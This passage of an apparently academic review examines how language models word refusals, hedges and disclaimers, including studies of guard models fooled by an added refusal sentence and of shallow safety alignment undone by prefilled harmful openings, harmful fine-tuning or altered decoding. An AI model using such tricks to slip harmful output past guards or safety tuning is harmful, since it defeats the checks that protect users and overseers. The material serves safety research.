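| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 2% | 33% | 7% |
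| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 14% | 84% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 22% | 52% | 45% |

The three older models come closest to a fixed script. Of GPT-4o's refusals without a reason, 72% were identical. Llama 3.1 8B mostly wrote "I can't fulfill that request", sometimes with "accommodate" as the verb, and Chae, Jin and Kim's list includes the same phrase frame. None of the 16 models softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I don't think I can", which research on human refusals treats as a standard way to be polite. This absence also suggests a limited repertoire. Developers may well prefer refusals without hedges, since a hedge could invite the user to argue.

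Some features of the newer models are harder to explain with a single script. On average, 39% of refusals gave substantial help of another kind, such as steps for securing one's own account instead of breaking into someone else's. The model has to fit this help to the request. Li and colleagues connect it with safe completions, a training approach in which the model gives whatever help it safely can.

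But Li and colleagues' codes record what a sentence does, not how it is worded. Their codebook gives both "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" and "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical" as examples of a moral reason, and the second would fit many requests. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's case, 91% of refusals included a statement that the request was wrong, but that figure doesn't distinguish varied wording from one template with a slot. Some of the added material is clearly stock. References to being an AI or to the model's role appeared in 68% of Gemini's refusals, and a general moral platitude appeared in 19% of Qwen3-32B's. Li and colleagues describe the newer refusals as more varied, but they give a share of identical wording only for GPT-4o. Their data are public, so someone could count phrase frames in the newer models' reasons.

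### Differences between harms and between generations

If a model assembles its refusals to fit the case, their parts should change with the kind of harm, and they do. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apology and the least condemnation, although about 40% still called the request wrong. Refusals about sexual and violent harms were the most direct and gave the least alternative help. Models expressed empathy in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes, compared with 8% of those about hate. Li and colleagues object that some of this empathy implies the user is mentally ill. The implication may be tactless, but a helpline for people with violent or sexual urges still suits only some requests.

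The evidence for composition is weaker than it looks, however, because a model with a separate stock refusal for each of the fourteen categories, triggered by that topic's vocabulary, would also produce different averages for different harms. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare refusals of different requests within one category and check whether the reasons and alternatives change with the details of the request. The present data allow little of this comparison because most categories contain only 10 to 16 prompts. These small samples also make the category figures for a single model unreliable. For example, GPT-4o's 20% refusal rate for specialized advice represents two refusals out of ten requests.

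Comparing the reasoning modes roughly tests whether more computation about a request changes the refusal. Across the four models, the rates of wording features differed by an average of only 2 percentage points between modes. The main exception was Qwen3-32B, where reasoning cut the share of refusals that gave no reason from 18% to 9%. Each model's style was also stable when Li and colleagues repeated the collection with a partly different set of prompts. These results suggest that training fixes much of a refusal's form, regardless of what determines the decision to refuse.

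Newer models have mostly stopped apologizing when they refuse. GPT-4o apologized in 94% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 40% and GPT-5.3 in 4%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from over 90% for Claude 3 Opus to 40% for Sonnet 3.7 and zero for Sonnet 4.6. Refusals without apologies can still be formulaic. The Llama 3.1 models never apologized but were among the most repetitive. OpenAI may also have replaced the apology with another formula, since offers of other help rose from 4% of refusals in GPT-4o to 85% in GPT-5.3. The newest models in the count date from early 2026, and later ones may differ.

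### Scoring refusals by their wording

Because refusals were so uniform, researchers have often identified them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares a phrase list with an independent judge on 160 answers. Of the 47 answers that the list flagged, 46 were refusals, a precision of 98%. But there were 80 refusals in all, so the list's recall, the share of refusals it found, was only 57.5%. It missed answers that declined without a stock phrase, for instance by objecting that the request would perpetuate a harmful stereotype.

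Phrase lists can also work well. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reviewers checked 504 answers by hand and found that the phrase list raised no false alarms and caught 98.5% of refusals. Presumably the models in that study nearly always used the listed phrases. Because a phrase list's count depends on how conventional a model's refusals are as well as how frequent they are, using one to compare models is risky. A list of apologies would have shown a sharp drop in refusals from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, although GPT-5.3 refused more of Li and colleagues' prompts (88% against 79%). A list of direct negations could miss about three in ten of Qwen3-8B's refusals but one in a hundred of Claude Opus 4.6's.

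The largest check against human labels is in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the safety benchmark that supplied most of Li and colleagues' prompts. It uses the same rule as Li and colleagues, classifying an answer by what it provides, regardless of how it begins. On 4,400 answers labeled this way, a phrase list's agreement with the human labels was only κ = 0.37, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.81 for a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels.

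Punctuation can distort a phrase search. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what to do in situations such as an application for housing assistance, and varied the nationality of the person concerned. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, and the original search pattern missed them because it contained a straight one. Without those refusals, the model appeared to refuse North Korean cases 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the real ratio was 1.76. A dictionary of hateful language wrongly flagged every refusal, because it includes "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

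Model judges avoid these particular mistakes, and they agree well on whether an answer is a refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a κ of about 0.95 between two judges on that question. The judges agreed much less on whether an answer complied unsafely, with a κ of 0.47 for one model's answers and 0.21 for another's.

Refusal wording can sway models that judge which answers are safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, so the correct verdict was a tie. They scored each judge from −100 (always against the apology) to 100 (always for it). GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o 83, while Command R scored −49 and its larger version, Command R Plus, was almost neutral at −2. In a more realistic test, they compared two models whose answers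 differed and added apologies to one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be less susceptible.

### Guard models and the refusal-cue shortcut

A guard model is a classifier that screens another model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Developers usually train it on labeled examples. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that two of the data sets used for this training have few or no refusals labeled "harmful". In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can therefore do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, even though models sometimes refuse and then comply in the same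 answer.

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards do this by adding one sentence of refusal to answers known to be harmful and changing nothing else. They tried three such sentences on nine guards, and counted the harmful answers for which at least one sentence flipped the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal. The table gives the results for 282 harmful answers with the added sentence at the start.

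| Guard model | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

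WildGuard's result is worse than it first appears because it recognized only 67% of the harmful answers before they were altered. Adding a refusal sentence flipped more than half of those correct verdicts. The effect also occurs when the sentence comes at the end of the answer. On a second test set, WildGuard failed on 59% of harmful answers altered this way.

WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two lopsided data sets. The Nemotron guards, which barely exceed their control rates, were trained on data from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 added safe answers that explain harms, offer alternatives or change the subject, as well as ones that refuse outright. This fits the idea that the guards learned the shortcut from their data, but doesn't prove it, because the guards also have different underlying models and nobody trained the same guard on both kinds of data.

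The shortcut also depends on more than single words. For one sentence, a fragment that contained no refusal flipped none of WildGuard's verdicts, the first words of the refusal flipped about 5%, and the complete sentence flipped 21%. So the guard responds to how fully the sentence expresses a refusal, and then misjudges the rest of the answer. Five of the guards also judge separately whether an answer is a refusal, and that verdict often stayed the same when the harm verdict flipped. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard 8B's harm verdict to unharmful, its refusal verdict changed only 19% of the time.

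Feng and colleagues removed most of the effect without retraining. In seven guards, they disabled the internal components associated with the shortcut, which made up at most 9% of those they could switch off. The average failure rate in the table's test fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained about as good at recognizing genuine refusals. Recognizing a refusal and treating it as proof of safety therefore seem to depend on partly different components. WildGuard's mistakes are a clear case of formulaic safety behavior, because its verdict changes with the wording while the harmful content stays the same. But WildGuard only classifies answers, so its mistakes are not evidence about what makes a model refuse a request.

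### Refusal rates and robustness

Models that write refusals can refuse often while repeating the same wording. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of Li and colleagues' prompts, more than any other model, usually in one short sentence without a reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always explained its refusals but refused only 55%, and a safety filter blocked roughly another 10%. These rates don't show whether the models would still refuse if the requests were worded differently, because Li and colleagues did not systematically reword them. They also included no harmless requests, so they could not detect a model that refuses too much. A model that understood all 200 prompts could produce the same counts as one that refused anything containing an alarming word.

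## Whether hedges track the model's uncertainty

The word "hedge" can refer to three things in a model's answers. An epistemic hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", lowers the commitment to a claim and is the only one of the three that expresses a degree of belief. A disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", describes the speaker and is equally true whether the answer is right or wrong. A softener, such as "I don't think I can", makes a refusal gentler, though Li and colleagues found none in the refusals they coded.

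If such hedges are compositional, they should vary with the model's reliability, not just the topic, and attach to the doubtful claim. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why a model's overall accuracy can't show whether they do. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its hedges don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

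Even a model's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias review, a correct answer usually has a 70–85% chance of getting a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. A hedge that exactly reported internal confidence would therefore still miss some errors. For this reason, many researchers compare hedges with the model's internal confidence instead of with the truth. By that standard, a false answer stated without a hedge counts as faithful if the model's internal confidence in it is high.

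### Comparing words with internal confidence

Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question 10 or 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can instead check how much probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote.

Researchers also need a score for decisiveness, which is how confident the wording sounds to a reader. A second language model usually assigns this score, and they check it against human ratings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives example ratings from five people on a scale of 0 to 100. A sentence beginning "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, and one beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. A plain statement with no hedge averaged 78, so readers take the absence of a hedge as confidence.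 Ratings also depend on the language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that Japanese speakers heard less confidence in strongly worded answers than speakers of six other languages did.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, combined the two quantities into a measure that most later studies use. For an answer that makes n claims,

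faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

In an invented example, a model says that a painter was Danish and gives 1861 as her year of birth. All 20 repeated answers agree that she was Danish, so confidence in that claim is 1. Eight of them give a different year, so confidence in the year is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If a plain statement has a decisiveness of 1 and "probably" has 0.65, the score depends on where the hedge goes:

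| Answer | Gap for nationality | Gap for year | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was Danish and was born in 1861" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "She was Danish and was probably born in 1861" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| "She was probably Danish and was born in 1861" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

The misplaced hedge does worse than no hedge at all.

To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva group answers by confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level equals its confidence, and confidence averages 0.5 across the levels. But a model with a purely formulaic hedge, one that gave every one-claim answer a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would average only 0.25. So a score between 0.5 and 0.75 is not evidence that hedges follow confidence.

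### Hedges in current models

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence.

Later models have improved only modestly. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten data sets and found average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts. Its own prompts, also called MetaFaith, tell a model to reflect on its confidence, and they improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues,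 2026) tested newer models with such prompts, using a refined version of the score. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, though a single stock hedge in every answer would probably have scored higher.

A model might still use hedges consistently by its own standard, for example by writing "perhaps" only when it is fairly sure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this in 13 models on 11 data sets. For each hedge phrase, the study averaged the model's internal confidence over all sentences containing it. If the phrases had distinct meanings, these averages would be well spread out. In GPT-5's answers, the spread between phrases within a data set was only 16% of their mean, while the average for a single phrase varied by 18% across data sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 8% and 11%. Readers can therefore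 infer little about a model's confidence from its choice of phrase unless they also know the task.

Most of the models ranked the phrases similarly across tasks, but the ranking included the option of using no hedge. Without that option, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small Qwen model. Whether a model hedges is therefore some guide to its confidence, but its choice of hedge is a much weaker one. All of these answers came from prompts that asked for hedges, and the questions had short factual answers. Hedges may track confidence less well in longer answers, since *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark of uncertainty in long and short answers, found that models struggle to express uncertainty in long ones.

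Models that reason at length before answering express doubt much more often, but Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that this can mostly reflect a learned style rather than lower confidence. They compared two ordinary tuned models with versions further trained on long reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 had written about mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose from 0.74 to 0.79. In Qwen2.5 7B, confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.82, but decisiveness fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.58.

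How well hedges track confidence also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Across the reasoning texts that Gani and colleagues studied, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with estimates from repeated sampling. The higher figure may be partly an artifact, because token probabilities reflect a sentence's wording as well as its content. Most of the negative findings about hedges come from repeated sampling, so they would be more convincing if several measures agreed.

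### How preference training affects hedges

Training on human preferences seems to discourage hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. Base models used more weakeners (such as "maybe") than strengtheners (such as "I'm certain"), and models trained with human feedback did the reverse. The study also used a public reward model to score possible openings to answers about capital cities (reward models stand in for human judges during training). Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The openings didn't include an answer, so the penalty for hedging couldn't depend on whether the hedge was warranted.

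The preference data behind that reward model showed a smaller bias. Weakeners appeared in 5.0% of the answers that human raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Raters didn't favor strengtheners, so they seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence.

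Current models that evaluate text may have a similar bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review 504 research papers, and all three gave confidently written versions lower scores after hedges were added. If developers use models like these to judge answers during training, the training could discourage hedges even where the evidence warrants them.

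The results in *MetaFaith* suggest that preference training may also weaken the link between hedges and confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across data sets. Only two of the 16 models had a clear positive correlation, the Llama 3.1 8B base model (0.65) and a version of Tulu 3 8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning (0.40). Neither had undergone preference training. The tuned Llama had a correlation of −0.09, and Tulu fell to −0.08 after direct preference optimization. But a Qwen base model also had only a weak correlation, and averages over data sets can't show whether a model hedges on the particular answers it is unsure of.

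Tuned models get slightly higher faithfulness scores. With the best prompt for each data set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 before tuning and 0.60 after. This may only mean that tuned models are better at following an instruction to hedge, since hedging more can raise the score even when the hedges are poorly placed. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning also made stated confidence match accuracy better on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were still a better guide to accuracy than hedges, and numerical confidence ratings were the worst.

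Counts of hedges in model and human writing fit the idea that tuning discourages hedging, though the samples are narrow. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Both the people and the models were trying to persuade quiz-takers, a task that rewards sounding sure. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) found that human facilitators also hedged more than a Llama model, though the difference was weaker. Jiang and Hyland similarly found that ChatGPT's essays used fewer phrases expressing stance. None of these counts shows whether the writers hedged the right claims.

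### Training hedges to follow confidence

Developers can train a model to express its confidence more faithfully. The simplest method, used in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), is to fine-tune the model on answers whose hedges match its confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues instead separate the estimate of confidence from the wording of the hedge.

In their method, the model writes several answers to a question and attaches a numerical confidence to every sentence. Training rewards answers whose numbers match the agreement among the samples, along with correct answers and proper formatting. The model also predicts how well its numbers match, and the accuracy of this prediction is

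Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

When an answer's confidence ratings are more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness signal by 1 + Z. This favors faithful answers where the model also judged its own performance accurately. After training, a different language model replaces the numerical ratings with suitable hedges.

The table shows average faithfulness on ten data sets. The trained models had learned from only one of them.

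| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with hedges in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last two rows are above the 0.75 that a uniform hedge would score. The improvement was also similar at all levels of confidence, whereas a uniform hedge would fail when the model was very sure or very unsure. This is good evidence that the trained models' confidence ratings vary with their internal confidence. It doesn't show that the models can choose suitable hedges themselves, because another model worded the hedges.

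Liu, Caciularu and colleagues kept the wording separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat itself, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize repetition. Fine-tuning on hedged answers had produced repetitive phrases and sentence structures. Human raters judged the rewritten answers more diverse in 98% of comparisons. A repetitive hedge can still be faithful if it appears on the right claims, and better wording can't fix a poor estimate of confidence, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) acknowledges about its own method of rewriting hedges.

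### Disclaimers by topic and audience

Disclaimers depend heavily on the topic, and risk is a poor explanation for the differences. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models 500 medical questions that patients commonly search for, three times each. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health and 14% of those about emergencies, but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, even though a dangerous drug combination can kill.

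The same study offers some evidence that models use judgment when adding disclaimers. Models that read medical images gave disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as X-rays showing pneumonia, than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of the most suspicious ones. The question was the same for every mammogram, so the difference must have come from the images. But even if disclaimers are more common for severe findings, they may not indicate whether the model has read the image correctly.

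The share of answers to the medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for models released in 2025. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model was not a medical professional but did not count advice to see a doctor, so some models may have replaced the first stock sentence with the second.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they use disclaimers. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each in three versions, from a clinician, a relative and the patient. Disclaimers appeared in 11% of the 35,055 answers, but 21 models used them in less than 2% of their answers and one used them in 91%. Patients and relatives got a disclaimer in 14% of answers, compared with 6% for clinicians. The clinical facts were the same in all three versions, so they can't explain this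 difference, though it may be sensible to caution a patient more than a psychiatrist. The versions also differed in style, from clinical shorthand to misspelled messages, so the models may have been responding to the writing as much as to the role.

Some safety tests encourage disclaimers by topic. *AILuminate* (2025), an industry benchmark, treats financial, medical, legal or electoral advice as unacceptable without a disclaimer. A developer could pass that part of the test by adding the same sentence to every answer on those subjects. *WildSEEK* (2026) instead asks for a specific disclaimer where an answer takes the place of professional judgment, and none where it isn't warranted, so adding the same sentence to every answer would fail the second requirement.

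Models may also learn hedging habits before any safety tuning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that expressions of certainty and doubt vary between domains in training text, and concluded that models' hedging probably reflects those conventions as well as uncertainty. Farzulla (2026), in *Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models*, applies the idea to disclaimers, which appeared in 78% of answers to finance prompts but 30% of answers to prompts about violence. The pattern persisted in models whose refusal tuning had been removed. Farzulla's evidence is weak because it comes from a single-author working paper and because prompts about finance and violence differ in more than genre.

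### Why hedges need a separate verdict from refusals

Fixed wording limits a hedge more than a refusal. One stock sentence is enough for refusals if the model uses it for the right requests, but a hedge has to convey a degree of confidence, and a single phrase can only separate "sure" from "less than sure". Current models make even that distinction unreliably, and they usually have to be told to hedge.

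Refusing well requires a model to recognize what a request would lead to, while hedging well requires it to estimate whether its own answer is right, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. The evidence supports calling most disclaimers formulaic and most epistemic hedges only loosely tied to the model's confidence. Counts of wording don't settle whether refusals are formulaic too.

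## Where tuned and base models differ within an answer

Researchers who have the weights of both a tuned model and its base model can compare the probabilities the two assign to every token at each position, and see where in an answer tuning has changed them. If refusal is a stock phrase, the models should differ mainly over the opening words; otherwise they should also differ partway through a harmful answer. The main measurements date from 2024 and cover two small models. They fit the stock-phrase prediction well, but some conclusions people might draw from them are doubtful.

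### Per-token KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. For a request x and the part of an answer before position k, written y<k, it is

Dₖ = Σ p_tuned(v | x, y<k) × log₂ [p_tuned(v | x, y<k) ÷ p_base(v | x, y<k)]

For each token v in the vocabulary, the formula divides the tuned model's probability by the base model's and expresses the ratio as a number of doublings. It then averages these numbers, weighting each by the tuned model's probability for that token. The result is 0 if the models assign identical probabilities, and large when the tuned model favors tokens that the base model would rarely produce.

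In an invented example, a user has made a harmful request and the answer has not begun:

| Next token | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.70 |

If "anything else" counts as a single token, the divergence is about 3.7 bits. Nearly all of it comes from "I", which tuning made 16 times as likely. Suppose that twenty tokens later the tuned model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.90 and the base model gives it 0.88. The divergence there is about 0.003 bits, more than a thousand times smaller.

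One answer gives a jagged series of such values, so researchers average over many. *SAVeR²* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, gives the formula for the average:

average divergence at position k = (1 ÷ |Dₖ|) × Σ KL(tuned ‖ base at position k)

Dₖ is the set of requests and answers in the test data that reach position k, |Dₖ| is its size, and the sum runs over the whole set.

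Both models have to receive the same text up to position k, and the researcher chooses that text. It can be an answer that the tuned model generated or a harmful answer that it would almost never generate, and the results mean different things in the two cases.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

These comparisons grew out of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as the other model's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003,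 which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that fully or partly refused them and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a handful of examples can teach a model the form of a refusal without teaching it to recognize every request it should refuse.

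In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by having a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's chosen token. The base model ranked this token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. They call the other 7.8% "shifted" positions, which were similarly rare in two other pairs of models.

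Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However". Others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot" and the start of "apologize". The models also differed most early in the answer. KL divergence fell as the answer went on, and soon after the fifth token the tuned model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five. *Nudging* (2024) found that tuned and base models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 50% made up 11% of all positions but over 80% of the shifted ones.

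Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an AI assistant. Their percentages support this less strongly than they seem to, because every position counts equally. In a 100-token refusal, "cannot" may be the only shifted token, but without it the answer might have been a set of instructions. The base model was also given the tuned model's preceding words at every step, so the comparison measures how well it can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than producing one on its own.

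Even when training shifts few tokens, those tokens need not be stylistic. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same measure to models trained on reasoning problems. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, close to Lin and colleagues' figure. After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, 95.1% were unshifted and only 0.2% were shifted, but both methods worked. The shifted tokens involved calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions.

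The hypothesis is still disputed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early evidence came mostly from tests of chat style, where a model can do well through largely cosmetic changes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters and critics have used "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" loosely, and proposes a stricter definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs. Even if the hypothesis is right about what tuning adds in general, it could leave open how well a tuned model decides whether to refuse, because that decision is neither knowledge nor a format.

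### Refusal openings in Llama 2 and Gemma

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The tuned Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only answers rated 5 as harmful.

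They then measured the effect of these openings without tuning by giving base models the first words of a refusal and letting them continue. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

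With the longest of these openings, the base models gave about as few harmful answers as the tuned models did without an added opening (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). The base models' training text contains many refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom then comply. The apology alone works less well, presumably because many things besides a refusal can follow it.

Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut, since tuning could make a model appear safe merely by raising the probability of a few opening words. But in this experiment, the experimenters supplied a refusal because they knew that every request was harmful. A tuned model has to identify harmful requests itself, and the experiment doesn't test how it does so.

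To test whether tuned models rely on the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far each tuned model's next-token probabilities diverged from its base model's at each point in a set of harmful answers. A version of GPT-3.5 with its safety training undone wrote these answers to the 330 requests. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, when the tuned model's probabilities were close to the base model's.

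Undoing the tuning produced a similar pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama further on 100 harmful examples, its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

Researchers call this pattern shallow safety alignment, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines it formally in terms of KL divergence.

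### How a low probability can hide unchanged behavior

Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why shallow alignment can escape notice. They split the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x after the first token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose tuning reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the harmful answer. But if anything causes the first token to appear, the model is certain to write the rest.

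The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. A base model might begin to comply with half of all harmful requests and finish the harmful answer in 80% of those cases, for an overall rate of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If tuning reduced compliant beginnings to one in 10,000 requests and changed nothing else, the model would still finish the harmful answer 80% of the time after a compliant beginning. But its overall rate would fall to 0.008%, a 5,000-fold improvement, and a test with 330 requests would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

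To distinguish this from a real change in later behavior, a tester has to replace the model's usual opening. Qi and colleagues did so by starting the tuned Llama's answers with the first tokens of harmful answers written by GPT-3.5. The model gave no harmful answers with no supplied tokens, but it gave them for 42.1% of requests after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

A compliant opening can also occur by chance. Qi and colleagues sampled answers under varied decoding settings, without supplying any words of the answer, and got harmful answers to 54.9% of requests. This fits the idea that tuning had made compliant openings rare without removing the harmful text that follows them, although unusual settings can also change the later tokens.

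### What the divergence measurements leave open

Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, which the tuned models would hardly ever write themselves. Those answers are the right text for predicting what a model does after its usual opening is replaced, but they don't show how tuning changed the answers the models normally give. The reasons in a tuned model's refusals might differ greatly from anything the base model would write, and divergence measured along harmful answers would not reflect that.

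For the same reason, the curve doesn't fully support Qi and colleagues' claim that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for departing from its original behavior. The per-token divergences add up to the total departure only on average over answers that the tuned model itself generates, and this curve was measured on another model's answers.

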